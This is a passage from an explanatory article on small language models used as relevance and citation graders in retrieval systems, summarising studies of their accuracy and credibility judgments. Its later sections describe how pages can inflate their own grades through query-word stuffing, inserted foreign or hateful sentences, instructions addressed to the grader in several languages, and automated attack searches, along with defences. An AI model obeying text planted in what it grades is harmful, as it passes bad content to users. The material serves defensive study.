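A RAG system could check its search results against one another, for example by using a product's manual to find errors on the seller's page. Kumar and colleagues found that burying the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's recall (here, the share of errors found) by only 2 to 5 points. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. But a plausible document that was the wrong source raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The grader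 therefore needs a way to identify which document to trust, because a disagreement between two pages about battery life doesn't show which one is right.

When the source is available, a small entailment model, which only decides whether one text follows from another, may be able to replace a general language model as the checker. In one test, the entailment model found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language model, and produced a quarter fewer false positives. But it did little better than chance on news summaries, which reword their sources.

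A reference answer is shorter than a source and easier to check against, but it may leave out correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judging by references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but the reference-based labels marked wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges with retrieved facts.

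References work best when a question has one answer. A judge could use a reference for "How many hours does this hearing aid run?" but would have trouble using one for "Which hearing aid should I buy?" News articles can be summarized in many acceptable ways, and Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided.

### Is checking easier than writing?

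The best general argument for using small models as graders is that checking an answer takes less ability than producing it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If grading documents worked the same way, a small model could reliably check material it couldn't have written.

The argument fails for some tasks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, giving one can be easier than judging someone else's. Suppose the task is to produce two networks with different structures. It is easy to draw two with different numbers of connections, but if someone else's two networks have the same number, it can be very hard to tell whether their structures differ.

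In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would be right about only the correct steps, so its two shares would be equal. The higher share therefore means only that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

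In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary-language reasoning without reference answers. Most judges recognized correct solutions fairly well, especially on easy problems, but their ability to catch wrong ones depended heavily on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones made a mistake early on and then reasoned consistently from it.

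The judges also tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, and 39% of the wrongful rejections the researchers examined contained such a mistake. So without a reference answer, checking partly requires solving the problem, which reduces its advantage over writing an answer.

A bigger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability. On the hardest and easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as useful as GPT-4o, but only because neither helped much. Filtering with either one raised the share of correct solutions by ten points at most, so a small judge isn't necessarily good enough just because it matches a large one.

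Zhou and colleagues studied problems with known answers, but a web page can contain errors that reasoning alone can't reveal. A grader without information on how long the hearing aid runs can only judge whether 40 hours is plausible, and a competent seller will have chosen a plausible figure.

### Judging with the answer supplied

Laddha and colleagues tested small judges under much easier conditions, since every judge saw the reference answer. The problems covered mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Phi-4 had the best result of the 16 judges, at 89.55% of 64,824 verdicts. Phi-4-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.22%.

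The judges' accuracy depended on the subject, even when the prompt included the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B graded 95.9% of mathematics solutions correctly, but only 58.7% of general reasoning solutions. The best judges scored 92 to 97% on mathematics and 76 to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

A document grader has to judge without a reference. Laddha and colleagues describe this as a harder task and leave it for future work.

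The judges also scored open-ended work from 1 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, Phi-4 fell to ninth place, with a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the scores of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason before answering, came first with 0.57. But Phi-4 came first on SummEval, a test of grading news summaries, where its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human scores. Its poor result on MT-Bench therefore doesn't extend to all open-ended grading. It may have done better on summaries because it could compare them with the original article. The MT-Bench ranking is also based on few conversations and on scores from other models.

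Combining small judges barely helped. The researchers formed ten panels of three from the five best judges and took majority votes. The best panel reached 89.61%, or 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone. If three judges were each wrong 11% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong in only

3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³ ≈ 3.4%

of cases. The panels were wrong about 10 to 11% of the time, so their members must have made mostly the same mistakes. A developer who runs three similar graders on each document would triple the cost for almost nothing.

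Debate made the judges worse. Three judges gave verdicts, criticized one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. The best debate, between three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04%, while one copy working alone scored 87.81%. The best debate between different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member working alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident but mistaken judge can cause the others to change correct verdicts. They tested only one debate procedure, on yes-or-no verdicts, so other procedures might do better.

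### When a small judge should reason at length

Laddha and colleagues tested 13 of the judges with output limits of 10 tokens, enough for a single word, and 8,192 tokens, enough for pages of reasoning. Eight of the 13 did better with the short limit on mathematics, while eight did better with the long one on general reasoning, some by a wide margin. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Across all subjects, reasoning lowered Phi-4's score by 2.4 points and raised Llama-3.2-1B's by 22 points.

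Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found a much clearer benefit. They tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where a judge has to pick the better of two answers, so guessing scores 50%. These are the percentages for the smallest and largest of the three:

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, direct verdict | 64 | 45 | 48 | 52 |
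| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning first | 83 | 47 | 48 | 70 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct verdict | 95 | 60 | 84 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, with a reference answer | 95 | 70 | 90 | 86 |
| Qwen3-4B, with a written rubric | 93 | 69 | 95 | 79 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 96 | 79 | 88 | 96 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning added about ten points on average and took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt added less than half as many points and took seven to nine times as much computation. Reasoning also made the model less likely to change its verdict when the researchers had another model pad out the worse answer. Its consistency rose from 74% to 83%.

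The two studies gave their judges different information, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on mathematics and other problems with definite answers. Laddha and colleagues supplied the reference answer, so the judge only had to check whether two results matched, and further reasoning gave it chances to change a correct verdict to a wrong one. The judge in Jayarao and colleagues' test usually had to work out the right answer itself, as a document grader does. Reasoning should help a grader find errors that are visible in the text, such as a total that doesn't add up, but it won't supply facts the grader lacks.

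Even with reasoning, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety questions. A reference answer written by a much larger model lowered its score on ordinary chat from 64% to 57%, so a very small judge may be unable to use good evidence. On safety questions, a specific written rubric helped the two larger models more than reasoning did, probably because the task is to apply a policy. A developer with rules about evidence, such as "reject any performance figure without a named test", might get a similar gain by writing them into the prompt, though none of these studies tested this on documents.

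### Checking a claim against a cited page

Citation checking is a closer comparison, because the judge reads a real web page and decides whether it supports a claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with links to their sources. A language model judged whether each linked page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

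Cited pages were usually relevant but supported the claim much less often. For GPT-5.4, 94% of cited pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate, at 77%, and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest of the leading commercial models, at 39%. When the researchers allowed GPT-5.4 up to 150 tool calls instead of two, its support rate fell from 79% to 17% while relevance stayed above 92%, so a check for relevance alone would have missed the drop.

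These figures depend on the judge, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Several members of the same team then tested the judges themselves in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They wrote a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and links to unrelated pages. This gave them 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page, each with one label for relevance and one for support. Six language models proposed the 1,248 labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

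The researchers then compared eight judges. Costs in this table are multiples of the cheapest judge's, and F1 treats "pass" as the answer to find:

| Judge | Cost | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
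| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

GPT-5-mini was the best judge of relevance and cost less than a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Its F1 was 0.908, but 79.3% of the pages were relevant, so a judge that passed every page would have an F1 of about 0.885, higher than six of the eight judges. Kappa is therefore a better measure here, and GPT-5-mini also had the highest kappa.

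Leung and colleagues call the eight judges statistically indistinguishable on support because their 95% confidence intervals all overlap, but this doesn't show that the judges are equally good. Only about 115 of the 624 pages supported their claims, so the F1 estimates are imprecise, and checking for overlap is a weak test for differences when all the judges graded the same pairs. The two judges with the highest kappa were also the two most expensive. The study can't rule out a moderate advantage for large models, but it does rule out cheap commercial judges being useless at this task.

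Judges with similar scores made very different mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had nearly the same F1 on support, and their false-rejection rates and F1 scores together imply the other two rows here:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on support | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported claims rejected | 18% | 47% |
| Unsupported claims passed | about 14% | about 2% |
| Precision | about 57% | about 84% |

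A medical information service might prefer GPT-OSS-120B, which passes little bad material but rejects almost half of the good material. A service that can't risk losing its only useful document might prefer GPT-5.4-mini. An average pass rate would also hide the difference between relevance and support. GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of all pairs, almost exactly the correct share, but only because it was too strict on relevance and too lenient on support.

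All eight judges were too strict on relevance, passing 43 to 72% of pages instead of 79%, whereas the small open models in the TREC tests mostly overrated relevance. The judges may have marked pages down on relevance for failing to support a claim, because the prompt asked whether the page provided "supporting information". Consistent with this, the labeling models disagreed most often about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

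When grading support, the judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the claims with planted errors, depending on the type of error. Most judges also rejected many claims that the page did support. If the judge used by Onweller and colleagues also tended to reject supported claims, the research agents' true support rates would be somewhat higher than 39 to 77%.

The judges did worse on the disputed cases, at least on relevance, where GPT-5-mini's F1 fell to 0.832 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 0.420. On support, the ranking changed and GPT-5.4-mini came first. The study is also limited because all the pairs come from one report and because the two winners, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, helped propose the labels. None of the judges is an open model with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the study's evidence for cheap judges applies only to cheap commercial models.

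### Finding one flaw in a long report

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They collected work by research agents, including final reports and records of each reasoning step and search, and had a language model introduce one specific flaw into each piece, such as missing evidence. Two annotators confirmed that the flaw was present in the altered version and absent from the original. A judge then scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

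No judge reliably preferred the version without the flaw. The best scores were 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in the use of tools and 47.5% for flaws in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a judge preferred the flawed version; it may usually have noticed no difference. Checking evidence was a particular weakness. GPT-5.4 detected 91% of structural errors in tool use (on just 11 pairs) but only 37% of cases where a step wasn't grounded in the evidence.

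More expensive judges did not score higher on reports, where GPT-5-mini scored 43.5%, GPT-5.4 38.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 35.0%. On tool use, however, Opus scored 53.0% and GPT-5-mini 34.8%. Qwen3-8B, the only judge under 14 billion parameters, did badly on everything, with 14.5% on reports, 3.8% on tool use and 0.7% on reasoning. A developer who reads that "small" judges can compete needs to know whether "small" means GPT-5-mini or something like Qwen3-8B.

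The results are compatible with those of Leung and colleagues because the tasks are very different. A citation judge gets one sentence and one page, with instructions that specify exactly what to compare. A judge in REFLECT has to find a single altered passage in a long text, without being told where to look, and adjust its overall score accordingly.

When Wang and colleagues had judges score the reports in pieces instead of whole, accuracy rose from 38% to 55% for GPT-5.4 and from 14.5% to 34% for Qwen3-8B. This brought the small model close to GPT-5.4's accuracy on whole reports. Splitting long documents before grading therefore seems worthwhile, though it makes some flaws harder to see, such as gradual drift off the subject.

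Document grading falls somewhere between the two tasks. Retrieved passages are often short, which helps, but a prompt for a general quality score doesn't specify a claim to check or provide anything to check it against. A designer can bring grading closer to the easier task by having the grader pick out the claim that answers the question and compare it with a second document.

### Judging whether a source is credible

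People who can't check a claim directly often ask who is making it. A manufacturer's manual deserves more trust than an anonymous post, even if both are fluent and on topic. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that research on RAG has paid little attention to whether retrieved sources are trustworthy. Evidence on how well small models judge this is similarly limited.

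The most direct test is *The SMeL Test* by Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025). They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants. They labeled each document with a matching web address. Because the subjects didn't exist, no model could check the claims from memory.

In one task, a model received one untrustworthy document that answered a question and 15 irrelevant ones. Its instructions were to ignore doubtful sources and to say "I don't know" if it had nothing reliable. Every model repeated the untrustworthy claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, which suggests that they could distinguish reliable from unreliable documents but acted on the difference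 only when they had an alternative.

Larger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 27B beat Gemma 3 4B by a meaningful margin only when the unreliable document had no named source, and Llama 3 70B arguably did worse than Llama 3 8B at resolving contradictions. Models that reason before answering did better, and o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model, beat GPT-4o.

Ahdritz and Kleiman tested models as writers, which answered questions from the documents. A grader has a simpler job. When asked directly, all the models could identify which sources were more trustworthy. This is some reason to have a separate grader rate credibility and ordinary code apply the pass mark, so that screening sources doesn't depend on the writer applying its own credibility judgments as it answers. But the test doesn't show how well such ratings would work on individual pages, and ranking Britannica above fan fiction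 is among the easiest credibility judgments.

A second version of the test came closer to separating credibility from style. It used 413 pairs of real news articles on the same events, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with a small contradictory detail added to each. Models generally made more errors on these than on the synthetic documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the similar writing styles made the sources harder to tell apart. If so, a seller who writes like a technical manual could seem more credible to a grader without offering better evidence.

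Relying on a source's name is also risky. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that read both images and text associate news outlets with particular levels of credibility, and warns that someone could exploit this to make bad content look trustworthy or good content look doubtful. The study covers only eight outlets and takes its ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose judgments are disputed.

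A system can also leave credibility out of the model's hands. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each type of source a fixed weight and multiplies it by the document's similarity to the question:

adjusted score = similarity × source weight

With invented weights of 0.9 for manuals and 0.5 for sellers' pages, a manual with a similarity of 0.70 would score 0.63 and a seller's page with a similarity of 0.80 would score 0.40. In a test on 120 health documents, this kind of weighting retrieved fewer unreliable documents and improved precision. It takes almost no compute, and a page's text can't change its weight. However, someone has to choose the weights, and every page of the same type gets the same one, so an honest seller's page would rank below an outdated manual.

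## How a document can raise its own grade when scored alone

A page's text can change its relevance grade, because the grader bases the grade on the text, but it can't change a fixed source weight. An author who can guess the question can use this in at least three ways: repeating the question's words without answering it, putting unrelated material inside a passage that does answer it, or adding a line addressed to the grader.

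In the hearing-aid search, a shop might put the question about battery life on a page that only sells cleaning cloths. It might copy the manual's battery section and insert an advertisement, so that the grader passes the advertisement because of the text around it. Or, like the seller in the earlier example, it might urge AI systems to rate the page highly. All three methods can work on a grader that sees one document at a time, though graders that compare several documents have further weaknesses.

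### What a pass was worth in 2024

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from the first half of 2024 or earlier. The test used 4,222 passages that seven search systems had returned for 129 questions from TREC's 2021 and 2022 collections. Human assessors had graded 33% of these passages 2 or 3.

The researchers used a cheaper and a more expensive model from each of four companies: Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, Command-R and Command-R+, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They added GPT-4o as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4. They gave each model three prompts. One contained little more than the grading scale, another asked for an explanation before the grade, and the third asked how useful the passage would be to someone writing a report.

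Agreement with the assessors generally rose with price, though some models were much better value than others. With the plainest prompt, grading the whole set cost $2.63 with Llama 3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4. Alaofi and colleagues describe the two models' agreement as similar, but the kappa calculated from their figures is about 0.38 for Llama and 0.47 for GPT-4. GPT-4o agreed with the assessors more than GPT-4 did and cost less than half as much. Most of the cheaper models had low agreement, and agreement varied substantially with the prompt for every cheaper model except Command-R.

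These are the results for the five best models with the plainest prompt. The kappas follow from the published accuracy and pass rates:

| Grader | Share of passages passed | Passes that were correct | Rejections that were correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% | 0.37 |
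| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% | 0.17 |

For every model, a rejection was more trustworthy than a pass. This was partly because two-thirds of the passages were irrelevant, so random verdicts would have made 67% of rejections correct and only 33% of passes. But the error rate for GPT-4's rejections was about three-quarters lower than chance, while the error rate for its passes was only about a third lower. A RAG system could therefore discard what most of these models rejected without losing much, but a pass was weak evidence that a passage was useful. GPT-4o was the exception. Its passes were the most reliable, but its figures imply that it rejected about a third of the relevant passages, compared with about 7% for Llama 3 70B.

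### Query words without an answer

Alaofi and colleagues read through the disagreements and noticed that wrongly passed passages often contained the question's words but nothing useful. On average, the passages that GPT-4 wrongly passed contained 80% of the question's words, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected and 74% for those it correctly passed. For all nine models, wrongly passed passages contained more of the question's words than correctly rejected ones.

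A passage that shares many words with a question is usually close to it in subject too, so a count like this can't show whether the shared words themselves raise the grade. The researchers therefore added either the whole question or its separate words to passages that deserved a 0. Some of these were strings of random dictionary words, and others were real passages that both the human assessors and the model under test had marked as irrelevant. Because each model had already rejected the real passages in their original form, any higher grade had to come from the addition.

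With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of the random strings a 3 once they contained the whole question. It made this mistake less often with the other two prompts. The real passages got more false grades than the random strings, but these were mostly 1s, which a filter with a pass mark of 2 would still reject. GPT-4o did well, especially on the random strings, but most of the other models were misled to some degree. Llama 3 8B is missing 17% of its results because, with some prompts, it had called too few passages irrelevant to supply the test.

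*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* separates the effect of including a question's words from the effect of answering it. The researchers took passages that both the assessors and the models had rejected and added one sentence to each. In one version, the sentence answered the question without using any of its words. In another, it used the question's words without answering it, and in a third, it was the question itself.

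Gemma-3-4B gave a 3 to most passages that contained the question, and it graded passages with stray query words about as highly as those with a real answer. Qwen-3-8B gave a 0 to most passages with stray query words, and both it and Mistral-7B were fairly robust even to the full question. Most of the models gave the passages with a real answer a 1 or a 2. The usual scale reserves a 2 for an answer buried in other material, as it was in these passages, so only the 1s are mistakes here, although the researchers treat the scarcity of 3s as a failure to recognize meaning. A system with Gemma as its grader could reject a page that answers the question in its own words and pass a useless one that repeats the question.

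A grader can react strongly to a question planted in a page even if most of its everyday mistakes have other causes. These experiments therefore don't necessarily contradict the weak correlation that Saha and colleagues found between shared vocabulary and Llama-3.1-8B's false passes. Saha and colleagues studied ordinary Wikipedia articles that search engines had already ranked highly, and nobody had stuffed a question into them. Llama's errors there look more like general leniency. It accepted more than half of the irrelevant articles even at ranks 700 to 800, where GPT-4.1-mini accepted about one in eight.

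In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) got a more encouraging result with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, using the plainest of the 2024 prompts and questions from TREC's 2019 and 2020 collections. Query words in an otherwise irrelevant or nonsensical passage had little effect on either model's grades. In the main tests, GPT-4o gave at most 0.2% of these passages a 3 and at most 1% a 2 or a 3, even when the words appeared three times. Llama gave at most 0.8% a 3. It gave fewer than 6% a 2 or higher in every arrangement except one, where the figure was 22.3% for no obvious reason.

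This robustness did not extend to two further tests, which used claims to check instead of questions. Repeating a claim puts an assertion into the passage. With scientific claims, Llama gave a 2 or a 3 to 25% of the irrelevant passages that repeated the claim and to 40% of the nonsensical ones. With claims about climate change, the rates were 16% and 35%. In three other collections, on finance, nutrition and COVID-19, they stayed below 4%. A system that grades pages for fact-checking may therefore be much easier to mislead than one that answers questions, even with the same grader.

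Repeating the question in passages that were already partly relevant also tended to raise their grades. GPT-4o raised 46% of them from a 2 to a 3 and lowered about 6%. A filter that passes every 2 and 3 would treat these passages much as before, but a system that keeps only the highest-graded passages might choose one with the repeated question over one without it. The test doesn't show how often the same change lifts a 1 to a 2, which would affect such a filter more.

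### Why kappa doesn't certify robustness

A developer who has measured a grader's kappa might hope that it also predicts resistance to keyword stuffing. Alaofi and colleagues checked this by computing a mean absolute error (MAE) for each test, the average gap between a model's grade *g* and the correct grade *h* over *n* passages:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ|*g* − *h*|

The correct grade here was always 0, so the MAE is the average grade. It doesn't show how many passages would get through a filter. With a pass mark of 2, an MAE of 0.5 could mean that half of the passages got a 1 and none passed, or that one in six got a 3 and passed.

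Graders that agreed more with humans tended to make smaller errors on stuffed passages. Over the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the Pearson correlation between kappa and the MAE in the keyword tests was −0.68, where −1 would mean that error falls in a perfectly straight line as kappa rises and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Choosing the grader with the higher kappa is therefore a reasonable start, but a linear relationship with kappa accounts for only 46% of the variation in keyword error (the square of the correlation). For text addressed to the grader, the correlation was −0.58 and the share only 34%. Both correlations are less certain than they would be with 27 independent data points, because the 27 combinations come from nine models.

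With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 gave a quarter of the random strings a perfect grade. Kappa does not reveal this problem, since it works out to about 0.47 with that prompt and about 0.49 with the prompt that asked for an explanation. By that measure the two prompts are nearly interchangeable, and the plainest is cheaper because the reply is a single number.

A few stuffed documents in a sample also barely change a grader's measured accuracy. If a grader is right about 90% of ordinary documents and wrong about every stuffed one, five stuffed documents in a sample of 1,000 lower its accuracy from 90% to 89.55%, a drop too small to notice. To find out whether a grader resists stuffing, a developer has to test it on stuffed documents, for example by taking pages that the grader rejects, adding the question to them and counting how many now pass.

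### Foreign content in a good passage

Tamber and Lin also reversed the experiment. They took the passage that a model scored highest for each question and inserted a sentence chosen at random from a large collection of web text. These are the grades when the sentence stood at the start of the passage:

| | Graded 3 | Graded 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one foreign sentence | 53.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o, two foreign sentences | 55.7% | 99.0% |
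| Llama-3.1-8B, one foreign sentence | 22.6% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two foreign sentences | 13.2% | 61.6% |

The position of the sentence affected how often GPT-4o gave a 3, but the share of passages graded 2 or higher never fell below 94%. Adding a second sentence didn't reliably lower the grades, even though it made more of the passage irrelevant.

Tamber and Lin count an attack as successful if the passage keeps a high grade. These passages were good to begin with, and the foreign sentence didn't raise their grades. There are no figures for the same passages without the added sentence. If nearly all of them started with the top grade of 3, the sentence lowered GPT-4o's grade for almost half of them and Llama's for more than three-quarters.

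Whether the grades are errors is also debatable, because the passage still answers the question. Passages in this collection average about three and a half sentences, so one added sentence is roughly a fifth of the text. A strict assessor would probably give a 2 for the extra material, a lenient one might give a 3, and hardly anyone would give a 0. At a pass mark of 2, GPT-4o's 97.9% is close to what a good relevance grader should score.

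The result is alarming only when a designer treats the relevance grade as a safety check. When the grader correctly passes the shop's copy of the manual, the advertisement in it also reaches the writer, as would a false statement about a competitor or an instruction to the writer.

Tamber and Lin compared passages containing a random sentence with passages containing a potentially hateful one of similar length. GPT-4o gave a 3 to 63% of the passages with a random sentence and 41% of those with a hateful one, but it still gave at least a 2 to 96% of the hateful versions. Llama hardly distinguished between them, giving a 3 to 28% and 27% respectively. The prompt didn't ask either model to look for hateful text, so these grades didn't violate its instructions.

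An attacker can have a language model write a good passage instead of finding one to copy. When GPT-4o wrote the passages, it gave 93 to 100% of them a 3 despite the foreign sentence, and the rate rose with passage length. It may have favoured its own writing, but the foreign sentence also makes up a smaller share of a longer passage. Llama gave about 95% of these passages at least a 2.

### Asking the grader to watch for foreign text

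The cheapest defence is a longer prompt. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o to give a 0 to any passage with harmful content that had nothing to do with the question, and never to give a 3 to a passage with completely unrelated content. These are the results on the 2019 questions, averaged over the different positions and numbers of sentences:

| | Usual prompt | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentence, graded 3 | 42.5% | 9.8% |
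| Random sentence, graded 2 or 3 | 96.6% | 89.5% |
| Hateful sentence, graded 3 | 24.0% | 0.9% |
| Hateful sentence, graded 2 or 3 | 76.9% | 16.9% |
| MAE against human grades on ordinary passages | 0.563 | 0.637 |

The results on the 2020 questions were similar. Tamber and Lin conclude that the success rates remain high. That is fair for hateful sentences, since about one in six passages containing them still did not get the 0 that the prompt required. But the 89.5% for random sentences mostly reflects grades the prompt allowed, because it ruled out a 3 but not a 2. GPT-4o followed the new rules much of the time, so it can evidently detect text that doesn't belong when asked.

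The defensive prompt also made the model grade ordinary passages less accurately. Its average error rose by 13% on the 2019 questions and by 22% on the 2020 ones. Using one grade to cover both relevance and content that doesn't belong seems to make the model worse at judging relevance, which is a reason to ask about the two separately. Tamber and Lin didn't try the defensive prompt on Llama, so the result may not carry over to small graders.

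They also trained two small classifiers to spot altered passages before grading. One was trained on random sentences. It missed about 1% or less of the passages with inserted sentences in most collections, but 9 to 13% in a collection of COVID-19 research. The other was trained only on hateful sentences. It missed 12 to 26% of the passages with random sentences and wrongly flagged nearly 13% of the unaltered passages in a collection of finance posts, perhaps because people there write coarsely. The accuracy of such detectors thus depends heavily on how closely their training data resembles the text they check.

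Alternatively, the grader could copy out only the sentences that answer the question and pass those to the writer. This would keep out most foreign text only if the grader selected well, and the cheap models in Saha and colleagues' test did not.

### Text addressed to the grader

Alaofi and colleagues also tried adding a line asserting that the passage deserved a high grade, which worked less well than repeating the question. All the larger models except Command-R+ graded every random string 0 and made fairly small errors on the real but irrelevant passages. About half of Claude 3 Haiku's replies to the altered random strings contained no readable grade, and the researchers left those replies out of the results. If a system passes documents whose grades it can't read, an author could get a page through by making the grader's reply unreadable.

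The good results may owe a lot to the mildness of that one line. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, a short preliminary study from July 2026, used instructions modelled on a public competition in misleading AI judges. They wrote the instructions, and the search phrases for a keyword test, in English, Arabic, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. The graders were GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, which are both too large to count as small models here. The figures are rates of grades that were too high:

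| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 22% | 26% |
| Query phrase in English | 27% | 38% |
| Query phrase in the other seven languages | 25–31% | 30–36% |
| Instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
| Instruction in the other seven languages | 18–38% | 31–62% |

Instructions in English did far more damage than query phrases, the opposite of the 2024 result. A low success rate for one instruction is therefore weak evidence of how well another would work.

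Query phrases worked about as well in translation as in English. Translated instructions affected GPT-OSS much less than English ones did, and in Swahili its rate was below the rate for untouched passages. Russian instructions affected Qwen the most. A filter that searches for suspicious English phrases would miss all the translated versions. Small differences in the table should be read with caution, because the study's text gives the rates without manipulation as 19% and 23%, three points lower than its table does.

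Vo and colleagues then had a model clean each passage before grading. This cut GPT-OSS's rate for English instructions from 69% to 25%. The cleaning model mostly missed query phrases until the researchers told it to look for them, and it still missed some reworded versions. Natural-looking but irrelevant text was the hardest to remove, and Qwen's rate for it reached 35% even after cleaning. Cleaning also sometimes deleted legitimate content.

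### Five judges under the same attacks

The question of whether a larger model resists instructions better needs several sizes under the same attacks. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis from October 2026, compares five judges in this way. An attack counted as successful if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or reversed its choice between two answers. Each rate rests on 200 attempts and has a margin of error of six or seven points. The thesis covers four attacks, of which these are the simplest and the most elaborate:

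| Judge | Direct command | Automated search for text that works |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

Maloyan concludes that a model's family and alignment training (the training that shapes how it responds to instructions) matter as well as its size. The two Gemma models are the best evidence. The larger one has nearly seven times as many parameters, but the automated search succeeded against both at almost the same rate. The larger model may have resisted the direct command a little better, though the margins of error overlap. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the five models, resisted the automated search better than both Gemmas.

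The case for alignment training in particular is weaker. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus clearly did best, but they differ from the open models in family, training, age and probably size, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. The judges were also grading answers and preferences, not search results, and some verdicts were choices between two texts. The rates are therefore useful for comparing the models, but not for estimating how often a web page would get past a document grader.

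Between 50 and 63% of the attacks on one open model also worked on another. This is a problem for anyone who uses an open model as a grader, because an attacker can download the same model or a similar one and practise on it unnoticed.

Panels helped much more here than they did with the ordinary mistakes in Laddha and colleagues' tests. In Maloyan's test, the automated search succeeded in 73.8% of attempts against Gemma-3-4B alone, 39.4% against a panel of three models from different families, and 19.3% against a panel of seven. Text that misleads one family often fails on another, and panels from a single family helped much less. But seven graders cost several times as much as one, and an attacker who tunes the text against the whole panel might succeed more often than this.

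### What a larger grader protects against

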